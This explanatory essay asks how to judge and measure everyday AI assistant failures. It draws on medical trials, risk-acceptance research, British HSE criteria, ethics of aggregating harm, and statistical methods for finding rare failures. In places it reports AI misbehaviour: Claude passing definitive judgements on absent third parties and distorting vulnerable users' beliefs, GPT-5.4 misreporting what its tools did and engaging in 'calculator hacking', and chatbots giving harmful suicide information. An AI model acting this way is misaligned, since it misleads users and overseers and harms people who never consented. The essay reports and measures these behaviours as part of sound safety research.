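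Getting no help is the most lenient baseline, but an assistant can still be worse than that. A person with chest pain who asks nobody may become frightened enough to call an ambulance, while one whom an assistant tells to take an antacid may not. Asking a friend is harder to rank, because friends know less medicine than an assistant does but can see that someone looks grey and is sweating, and can drive them to hospital.

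The fairest test is usually to compare people who have an assistant with similar people who do what they normally would. Andrew Bean and colleagues did this in a trial led by the University of Oxford, with 1,298 members of the British public. They gave each person medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked which condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned some people to one of three AI models and told the rest to use whatever they normally would at home, which was often a search engine.

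Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* notes in its summary of the trial that they were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

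Much of the models' knowledge was lost because people left out symptoms that mattered and had trouble using the models' suggestions. The trial shows why an assistant shouldn't be judged by its exam results. Bean and colleagues counted wrong decisions whether the model or the user was at fault, just as Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. This is the right approach for safety because the patient is equally ill in both cases.

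The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024 and far behind today's best models, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The participants also weren't really ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. But more medical knowledge alone couldn't have closed much of the gap, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts. A newer assistant would have to ask about symptoms that people forget to mention and give advice that is harder to misread. Current models may well do this better, but finding out would require repeating the trial with them, because another medical exam wouldn't test those skills.

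Professionals can fail to benefit from a capable model. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Ethan Goh and colleagues, access to a model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. Requiring a doctor to check the assistant's advice therefore doesn't guarantee better results than the doctor would get alone.

### Counting the harm that an assistant prevents

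The quantity that matters most for deciding whether people are better off with an assistant is net harm:

net harm = harm with the assistant − harm the same people would have suffered without it

If the result is negative, the assistant prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that a million people need to know the dose of a medicine, and that an assistant's answers make 1 in 10,000 of them ill. (These are new invented numbers, and the formula assumes that all the illnesses are equally serious.)

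| What people would do without the assistant | Number of people | Ill without the assistant | Ill with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the packet or search the web | 600,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 100,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Guess | 300,000 | 300 | 30 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **361** | **100** |

The assistant prevents 261 illnesses overall. A company or regulator that looked only at the 100 people who fell ill after using it might shut it down, which would make things much worse. The gross number of failures is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to allow an assistant.

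But the total includes a group for whom the assistant is harmful. People who would have asked a pharmacist are ten times as likely to fall ill if they use the assistant instead. The company could help them without taking anything away from the others, for instance by having the assistant suggest a pharmacist whenever one is likely to be available. As with the school buses, the good total justifies keeping the service but not its faults. If 40 of the 100 illnesses came from a single confusion between two medicines, the 261 prevented illnesses would be no reason to leave it uncorrected.

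Net harm also depends on how much more people use a service once it becomes easier. Cheap driverless taxis could lead people to travel more. With an injury crash rate 82% below the human one, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before these crashes increased. An increase in use that large seems unlikely for taxis but much more plausible for assistants, since asking a question takes seconds and people now ask about things they would never have taken to a doctor. Some of these extra questions help catch an illness early, while others cause a week of worry over a harmless twinge or lead someone to take a supplement they would otherwise never have heard of.

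The same reasoning applies to delaying a release. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that used a model to compare introducing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they are much safer. In the model, introducing them earlier prevented more harm, because human drivers go on crashing in the meantime. This argument applies to assistants only where they are better than the alternative. Bean and colleagues did not find that they were better for medical decisions when they tested models from 2024.

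Net harm is rarely measured because it depends partly on harms that were prevented, which usually go unrecorded. A person poisoned by a wrong dose may appear in hospital records, but someone who got the right dose instead of guessing won't. Users' own accounts don't solve this problem. The Mental Health UK poll counted both users whom a chatbot had helped to avoid a possible crisis and users who had received harmful information about suicide, but subtracting one count from the other wouldn't give the net harm, because the two experiences don't involve the same amount of harm.

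A randomised trial would solve this problem but create others. Serious injuries are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of people to detect a difference. It would also be difficult to find a control group that doesn't use AI assistants, because more than a billion people use them and search engines put AI-written answers above their results. By the time the results appear, the company has usually replaced the model. Waymo can combine the miles driven with several generations of its software because it counts every mile and every serious crash. AI companies know how many conversations took place but very little about what happened to people afterwards.

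AI companies could still measure parts of net harm. They could ask a random sample of users what they would have done without the assistant, which would give them the first two columns of the table. They could also run trials with simulated cases like those in the Oxford study, where a wrong decision hurts nobody and the results arrive within weeks. The trials would measure decisions instead of injuries, but they would show whether the assistant improved those decisions.

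### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many AI developers already estimate *marginal risk* when they assess their models' most dangerous abilities. This is the difference between the risk with the new model and the risk at some baseline. The comparison is reasonable because if a model repeats a fact that is in every library, withdrawing the model protects hardly anyone, and it would be unfair to blame the company for harm that would have happened anyway.

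Each developer chooses its own baseline, and that choice can determine whether its assistant appears to add risk or reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues found that some compare their model with human performance and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. In the example above, the assistant makes 10 people ill for every 100,000 who ask about a dose. Its marginal risk is zero compared with a web search, 9 extra illnesses compared with a pharmacist, and 90 fewer illnesses compared with guessing. Three companies could publish these three numbers about equally dangerous assistants, and a reader would think that the assistants differed greatly in safety.

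In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies in these industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk and leave companies to prove that they meet it. AI companies, by contrast, have mainly governed themselves.

A baseline that includes earlier AI products creates a further problem, because it can rise. Suppose a company allows each new model to cause up to 5% more harm than the one before, on the grounds that 5% is within the margin of error. After ten releases the total increase could be:

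1.05^10 ≈ 1.63, or 63% more harm than at the start

Risk can grow across the whole industry without anyone detecting it, even if every release passes its test. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that comparing models with competitors' models may make it worse. If five popular assistants all encourage crash diets, each company can truthfully say that a teenager could get the same advice from the other four. Each assistant's marginal risk is then close to zero, although together they may be doing a great deal of damage.

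The French railway rule also compares new systems with existing ones, but it is less prone to this drift because it doesn't allow a new railway to be any worse. The rule's strictness depends on measuring well enough to notice when something is slightly worse, and on which existing system people choose for the comparison. An assistant can stay mediocre forever if it only has to match the average competitor rather than the best one.

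A fixed baseline would stop the drift. A regulator could hold every later model to the results of people who use no AI assistant, or to the best result that any assistant has achieved so far. The first standard would become less realistic over time, as fewer people remember how to manage without an assistant and the websites they relied on shut down. It would also become too lenient, like the German railway limit based on an old death rate for children. The second would keep up with progress, but a company could meet it by making its assistant refuse difficult questions, unless the regulator also counted the people left without help.

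Everyday failures are best judged against both baselines. Comparing an assistant with how people do without one shows whether it does more good than harm, and comparing it with the best existing assistant shows how much of the remaining harm is avoidable. An assistant that gives wrong doses far less often than people guessing on their own, but twice as often as its best competitor, passes the first comparison but still has a fault to correct.

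## Does it matter who bears the risk and how many share it?

Comparing an assistant with its alternatives shows how much total harm it does, but people don't judge risks by that alone. Many accept greater danger from a hobby than they would from a chemical plant next door. The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure this difference in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than those others impose on it.

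### Starr's factor of a thousand

Starr inferred what people accept from what they do, a method known as revealed preference. He estimated the risk of death from activities such as skiing and air travel and the dollar value of their benefits, then plotted one against the other. By his estimates, the voluntary activities were about a thousand times riskier than involuntary ones with similar benefits. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would take eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

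Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis on the same data and got different results. Starr had only four involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so their position on the chart was arbitrary. Without them, accepted risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities, but with less than the square for voluntary ones. The two curves cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit.

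The estimates of benefit also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much the economy would shrink without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the industry's output. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and control affect what people accept, but called any numerical ratio based on these data speculative. Starr had attached caveats to his results, but people who cited him often left them out.

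It is therefore reasonable to set stricter limits for imposed risks, but not to base them on the factor of a thousand. HSE's limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

### Asking people instead

Starr's method also assumes that society has already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues doubted this, so for *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power.

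Some participants rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. They could also say that a higher risk would be acceptable. Finally, they rated each risk on nine scales, such as how voluntary, new, controllable and dreaded it was.

The participants thought most of the risks were too high. Their ratings of existing risks were barely related to their ratings of benefits, but the levels of risk they considered acceptable rose with the benefit. They agreed with Starr that a greater benefit justifies a greater risk, but not that society had already balanced the two correctly.

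The nine scales largely reduced to two. "Dread" covered risks that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. "Unknown risk" covered those that are new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that dread better predicted how strictly people wanted a hazard regulated. Experts' ratings of risk followed annual deaths much more closely.

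Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, and dread had become more influential. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10. On this scale, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people.

The surveys support the main objection to Starr, that past behaviour doesn't show what people should accept. Accident statistics record how dangerous something was, but not how dangerous people thought it was. Someone who bought a car without seat belts in 1960 may have had no idea how much a belt would help, so the purchase doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. But the surveys don't show what people should accept either. People can tell a researcher that skiing ought to be safer without having to give anything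 up for it, and how much they dread an activity is a poor predictor of how many injuries it causes.

Dread could also mislead an AI company. The company should take a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot very seriously, but a fault that makes the chatbot give wrong medication doses could injure more people, even though it sounds mundane.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

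An adult who asks an assistant about a rash has chosen to ask and benefits if the answer is good. This is a reason to let adults take greater risks when using an assistant than anyone may impose on a stranger. The reason is weaker than it is for skiing, because a skier can see the slope and probably knows someone who has broken a leg on one, while an assistant's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones.

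Users can't easily look up the failure rate either. Belli points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that AI companies run their own safety tests and decide for themselves what counts as harmful. Researchers can study public social media from the outside, but only the user and the company can see a chat, so an outside audit may depend on users donating their conversations. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team and saw social media companies offer researchers access to data and later withdraw it.

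A notice that the assistant can make mistakes is little help, because it would be equally true whether one answer in ten were wrong or one in a million. A user's consent to the risk would count for more if the company published a failure rate for the kind of question the user was asking. It counts for almost nothing when the company knows about a particular fault and the user doesn't.

Children can choose to open an assistant, but society doesn't usually let them decide for themselves what risks to take. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in England. The death rate from such activities had been low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for much greater dangers, such as explosives factories. But after a public consultation supported licensing, the government introduced it for companies that sell adventure activities to young people. HSE explained that society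 expects a very high standard of care from these organisations. It would be odd to expect much less from a company whose assistant talks to children about their health.

A person in crisis may also struggle to judge a reply. Sharma and colleagues found users who treated Claude as an authority over them, calling it "Master" or "guru" and asking its permission for basic decisions. Some wrote "you know better than me". A company can't excuse bad advice to these users by saying they chose to follow it.

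The people a user talks about haven't consented to the risk that the assistant gets something wrong. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude definitively judged someone it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told the user what to do about the relationship. If Claude was wrong, a partner could lose a relationship because of a conversation they never saw. Similarly, an employer might reject a job applicant because an assistant invented a fraud conviction, and the applicant may never find out why.

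Private individuals whom an assistant falsely accuses get little or none of its benefit, and warning the user doesn't protect them. False accusations against them therefore deserve a stricter limit than errors that mainly affect the user, even when the harm is the same size. Domestic gas is a similar case. In the late 1990s it killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, below the level HSE usually regards as broadly acceptable. Gas accidents still caused public concern, particularly when landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money and left their tenants to bear the risk.

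### Fifty deaths at once

British regulators have a criterion based on how many people share a risk, but it applies only when many could die together. HSE based it on disasters that Britain already took precautions against. On Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, safety improvements at industrial plants had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded in 1992 that society would tolerate a risk of at most about 1 in 1,000 per year for a major disaster, and preferably less than 1 in 5,000.

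Under HSE's 2001 framework, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE later estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded this level. The number of people who could die in a single accident also affects how much an employer must spend on safety. HSE's guidance on these sites, *COMAH Safety Reports*, describes the concern as "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

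This criterion would be almost useless for everyday AI failures. For a plant exactly at the limit, counting only accidents that kill 50 people, the expected number of deaths is:

50 deaths × 1/5,000 per year = 0.01 deaths per year, or one per century

An assistant that caused 50 separate deaths every year would kill 5,000 times as many people, but the criterion would never apply because the deaths wouldn't happen together.

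There are reasons to treat a disaster as worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. It can overwhelm hospitals, and a nuclear accident can make land unusable for years. Some analysts allow for this by raising the number of deaths in each accident to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.2, for example, 100 deaths in one accident would count as much as about 250 separate deaths.

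Slovic and colleagues doubt that any simple formula of this kind can work. They suggest that an accident's effect on society depends partly on what it reveals about future danger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for example, killed nobody immediately but transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to large accidents takes safety money away from preventing small ones. This could be a bad trade, because most people who die prematurely don't die in a collective disaster (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993, *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*).

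A single death involving an AI assistant is reason enough to act if it exposes a fault that could hurt many other users, whether all at once or over time.

HSE also had to deal with scattered deaths. Most deaths from a nuclear accident would be cancers that appeared decades later in a large population, where nobody could tell them from other cancers. HSE counted these deaths anyway, and gave an accident likely to cause about 1,000 such deaths as an example of a serious one.

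### Should small harms be added up?

Radiation specialists routinely add up very small risks. For a planned release of radioactive waste, they total the doses to everyone it will ever reach and call the result the collective dose. If 100 million people each receive 0.001 millisieverts, the collective dose is 100 sieverts. The linear model, with a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, predicts five deaths from that dose, although each person's risk is 1 in 20 million.

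In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a reason for adding up small harms. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand times, and no single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together the turns cause agony. The torturers then switch to turning every victim's dial once each, so none of them makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. The victims suffer as much as before, so it would be absurd to say that the torturers have stopped doing wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself.

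This applies most directly to harms that accumulate, such as when an assistant flatters a user a little in every conversation until the user stops listening to their friends. A wrong dose, by contrast, seriously harms a few people and does not affect the rest. The argument for adding up those cases is simpler because each one is an actual injury.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose showed in the 1980s that people at low risk can account for much of the harm in a population. One of his examples was Down's syndrome, which is more common in babies born to older mothers. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, but there were so many of them that they had about half of the babies with the condition. Rose also described a "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits the population offers little to each person who takes part.

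The same could be true of an AI assistant's users. In this invented example, a small group is 50 times more likely to be injured:

| Users | Number | Each person's yearly risk of injury | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 990 million | 1 in a million | 990 |
| People in crisis | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |

Two-thirds of the injuries happen to people whose individual risk is tiny, so a company that protected only users in crisis would not prevent most of the harm.

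Other philosophers object to adding up harms and benefits across people because trivial benefits to many can then outweigh a serious harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should free him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's complaint compares with his. On this view, the station must be able to justify its decision to each person separately.

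This view's implications for risk are less clear. If an assistant is useful to a billion people and gives each a one in ten million chance of death, the company could perhaps justify that chance to each of them beforehand, even though about 100 will die. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging risks by each person's chances in advance. The alternative is to consider the complaints of the people who actually die, but this could rule out almost everything, including air travel, because some deaths are practically certain.

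Much depends on this choice. Suppose a safety check would take ten seconds a year from each of a billion users and prevent three deaths, each of which would have shortened someone's life by 40 years.

- Added up, the check costs about 317 years of people's time and saves 120 years of life, so it isn't worthwhile.
- Judged by each user's chances, it costs ten seconds and saves an average of about four seconds of life, so again it isn't worthwhile.
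- Judged by the people who would otherwise die, it is obviously worthwhile, because nobody else loses more than ten seconds.

The first two calculations treat ten seconds of waiting as equal to ten seconds of lost life, which overstates the burden of the safety check, since waiting is only annoying. But they show that adding up harms doesn't always favour more safety, because small inconveniences are added up too. The dispute matters much less when a correction puts almost no burden on users, because all three approaches then favour making it.

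HSE combines the two ideas. It calls its upper limit "equity-based" because the limit protects everyone, regardless of the benefits to others. Below the limit, it weighs costs against benefits, an approach it calls "utility-based". HSE warns that comparing costs and benefits puts no ceiling on the risk to one person, and that a limit for every individual can encourage decisions based on unrealistic worst cases.

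The combination would suit AI assistants well. A company could use total harm to decide which faults to work on first, and a limit on individual risk to make sure no group of users bears too much risk for everyone else's convenience.

### When a low average hides a high risk

In the table above, the average risk of injury is about 1 in 670,000 per year. The risk to a person in crisis is more than 30 times higher, but the average barely shows it because such people make up only 1% of users.

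Research on real conversations provides some evidence of this inequality. Sharma and colleagues found that as vulnerability and similar warning signs became more serious, conversations were generally more likely to have the potential to distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions, and signs that this had actually happened became more common. The users most exposed to the failure therefore seem to include those least able to give meaningful consent.

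Vulnerable people face a higher risk, but the study doesn't show that Claude treats them worse. They may bring it harder problems, or ask more often for reassurance that it shouldn't give. Whatever the cause, the company still needs to measure the risk to them separately.

The problem may also be growing. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, people may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

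HSE's nuclear calculations suggest one way to keep the average from hiding these users. HSE starts with a hypothetical person at the greatest risk from a plant, then allows for the fact that real people don't stay beside it all day. An AI company could similarly estimate the risk to a 15-year-old with suicidal thoughts who talks to its assistant every night. It would need to base the estimate on how such teenagers actually use the assistant to avoid HSE's problem of unrealistic worst cases.

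Protecting a small group is harder than measuring its risk. Rose distinguished between finding the people at high risk and lowering the risk for everyone. An assistant can give extra help to someone it recognises is in crisis, but Peart and colleagues found that assistants often respond poorly to distress that emerges gradually. Improving the assistant's ordinary replies, for instance by making it less ready to confirm a user's suspicions, also helps the users in crisis whom it fails to recognise.

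It would also help to know how many people the failures affect. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so their estimate of 76,000 seriously distorting conversations a day could mean 76,000 people with one bad conversation each, or a much smaller number who have several every day. The total would be the same, but the risk to each person would be very different. A company could find out by counting the accounts the flagged conversations came from.

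## Can anyone show that a failure rate is below a limit?

A limit on failures is of little use if nobody can check whether an assistant meets it. AI companies can now do this for fairly common failures in ordinary chat, but nobody can yet show that an assistant gives fatal advice in fewer than one in a million conversations about medicines. Outsiders can check much less than the companies can.

### The rule of three

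Suppose a company reads 1,000 conversations and finds no failures. The failure rate may be zero, or the company may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent conversations is:

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually ask which rate would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives:

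n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, who may take a run of operations without complications as proof that there is no risk. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

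Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure. If one failure turns up, the company needs about 4.7 million conversations in total. Even an assistant that meets the limit will often fail this test. If its true rate is one in two million, it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million conversations without a failure.

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent, so three million versions of the same question don't count as three million trials. The conversations must also be a random sample of those the limit covers. If one conversation in 1,000 is about medicine doses, three million random conversations include only about 3,000 on doses. Finding no failures then shows only that the assistant gets the dose wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 of these conversations.

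### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this kind of calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. American roads had roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. More precise comparisons take much longer, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. That would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. Ten years later, Waymo's 271 million miles are only approaching the bottom of that range, and the company still can't compare deaths separately.

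More common events require less test driving. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop calculated from the same research that about a million miles would be enough for crashes, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that those miles would have to cover the same range of conditions as human driving, in the same proportions.

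The way a car is built is also evidence of its safety, along with its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on the same list, a researcher who had reworked the problem pointed out that nobody builds a car without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it. Miles without an accident add to that confidence, though strong claims remain hard to prove. Evidence of this kind helps less with AI assistants because, while an engineer can inspect a filter that checks doses against a list, nobody can inspect a model and work out how often it will encourage a delusion.

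AI companies have plenty of trials. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day has three million in less than an hour. But wrong answers usually aren't obvious the way a crash is, so somebody has to find them.

### Finding rare failures

Companies search for failures with automated detectors. Suppose that 0.05% of messages are of a dangerous kind, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages:

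| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 9,995 | 10,445 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,505 | 989,555 |
| **Total** | **500** | **999,500** | **1,000,000** |

Only 450 of the 10,445 flags are right, or about 4%.

A company that counted every flagged message as dangerous would overstate the share of dangerous messages by a factor of about 21. It could subtract the false alarms it expects, but it would need to know their rate very precisely. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages and the company believed the rate was 0.9%, it would estimate that 0.16% of messages were dangerous, more than three times the true figure.

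Reviewers can read the flagged messages and discard the false alarms. Finding the dangerous messages that weren't flagged is harder, because a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find one. If reviewers read 3,000 and found none, by the rule of three there could still be up to 990 missed messages in the million, which is twice the true number of dangerous messages.

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran into these problems when they measured how often users abuse chatbots. They applied a list of word patterns and a standard harassment detector to 777,453 conversations. Together these flagged 3.0% of users' messages, but after checking samples of the flagged messages, the researchers estimated the real figure at 0.90%. Only 7% of the flagged messages were flagged by both detectors. The researchers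 also checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases. That sample is too small to give a rate, but it suggests that 0.90% could be far too low.

### Hard tests and real conversations

It is much cheaper to test a model on prompts that are likely to go wrong. Engineers then get plenty of failures to study, but the failure rate depends on which prompts they chose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, published rates from both hard prompts and real conversations. For unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, they found:

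| Model | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Failures on hard prompts | Ratio between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 5.1% | About 910 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.5 | 7.2% | About 1,300 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 4.7% | About 940 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 1.3% | About 350 |

The real rates are so much lower partly because they cover all replies, including ones about recipes. They therefore don't show how often ChatGPT fails people at risk. Calculating that would require OpenAI to publish how many of the replies went to such people.

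Hard-prompt results can't be converted into real rates with a fixed factor, because the ratio between them changes from model to model. They can also mislead about whether a new model is better or worse. GPT-5.1 did much worse on the hard prompts than GPT-5, but its rate in real use was almost the same. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, which is about what chance would produce. A worse test score is still a reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence of a higher real rate than companies might hope.

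### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict a new model's failure rates before its release. They took a random sample of past conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of failure. After the release, they graded real replies the same way and compared the results. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

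This method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But the worst prediction for GPT-5.4, on "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of failure, the method did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2.

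Rare failures remain out of reach. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 real conversations, and they assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of failure if it appeared at least ten times. To be almost certain of ten appearances, they needed a failure common enough to appear about 20 times on average:

20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 1 in 35,000

OpenAI doesn't expect to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages for the kinds of failure it already tracks. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

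The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A rate measured on this sample may not hold for the excluded conversations, and some people may well use temporary chats for the things they least want recorded.

### When the model changes

Model updates weaken the evidence from earlier conversations. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm somewhat less often than GPT-5.2, but it misreported what its tools had done about three times as often (207 replies per 100,000, up from 65). An old model's failure rate is a sensible first guess for a new model's, but it isn't proof that the new model meets a limit.

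Rates can also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more while one model was in service than between successive models. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation.

A strict regulator could make companies start counting again after every update. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 conversations of any kind, this would take 300,000 new conversations without a failure, which a large company would have within minutes. A limit of one wrong dose per million conversations about doses would take much longer to test. If one conversation in 1,000 is about doses, the company would need three billion conversations, which would take a month at 100 million a day. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a month after GPT-5.1, so the test of GPT-5.1 would have finished at about the time its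 successor came out.

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Because counting failures takes so many conversations, researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked a model the same question many times to measure how likely that question was to produce a bad answer. Most questions almost never do, so much of the risk comes from the few worst ones. They found that the highest probability of a bad answer in a set of questions rises in a regular way as the set grows, so they could fit a line to the ten worst questions in a small set and extend it to a larger one.

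Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The researchers never extrapolated to a set more than 1,000 times larger than their sample, and they assumed that users would keep asking the same kinds of questions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then collected its harmful answers. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers to a question, they could estimate a failure probability of around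 1 in 10,000. But small changes in a question's wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in ordinary use.

That method requires access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only the model's answers. They started with random prompts, kept the ones that produced the worst answers, generated similar prompts and repeated the process. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of:

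0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

Researchers needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models ran on far too long. Their prompts were artificial, though, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how often this happens in real use.

A related problem is how to produce typical examples of a rare failure so that engineers can study it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for doing this. They had a small model write a billion answers, which gave them a large set of real examples to compare with. None of the methods was both efficient and accurate. The most accurate ones still had to sample the model many times to find examples, which researchers were trying to avoid.

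Forecasts like these can help a company find faults before its users do, but they are too imprecise to show that its failure rate is below a limit. If a forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten, it would have to be below one in ten million to give much confidence that the true rate is below one in a million.

### What outsiders can measure

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the replay method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They wanted to find out what people without access to private chats could measure. Predictions from about 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of the predictions were wrong by a factor of at most about eleven.

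An outsider could therefore probably tell if a chatbot was failing 20 times as often as a limit allowed, but not if it was failing twice as often. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most relevant to agents, because WildChat is mostly short chats. Outsiders couldn't have measured these errors themselves, because doing so required OpenAI's private data.

News reports are the other main public source. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which uses AI to sort news articles.

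An incident reaches these databases only if someone notices the harm, realises that AI was involved, keeps a record and makes it public. The people who run the database must then find the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person with money and a lawyer is likely to be included, while slow harm to many people in a poor country usually isn't.

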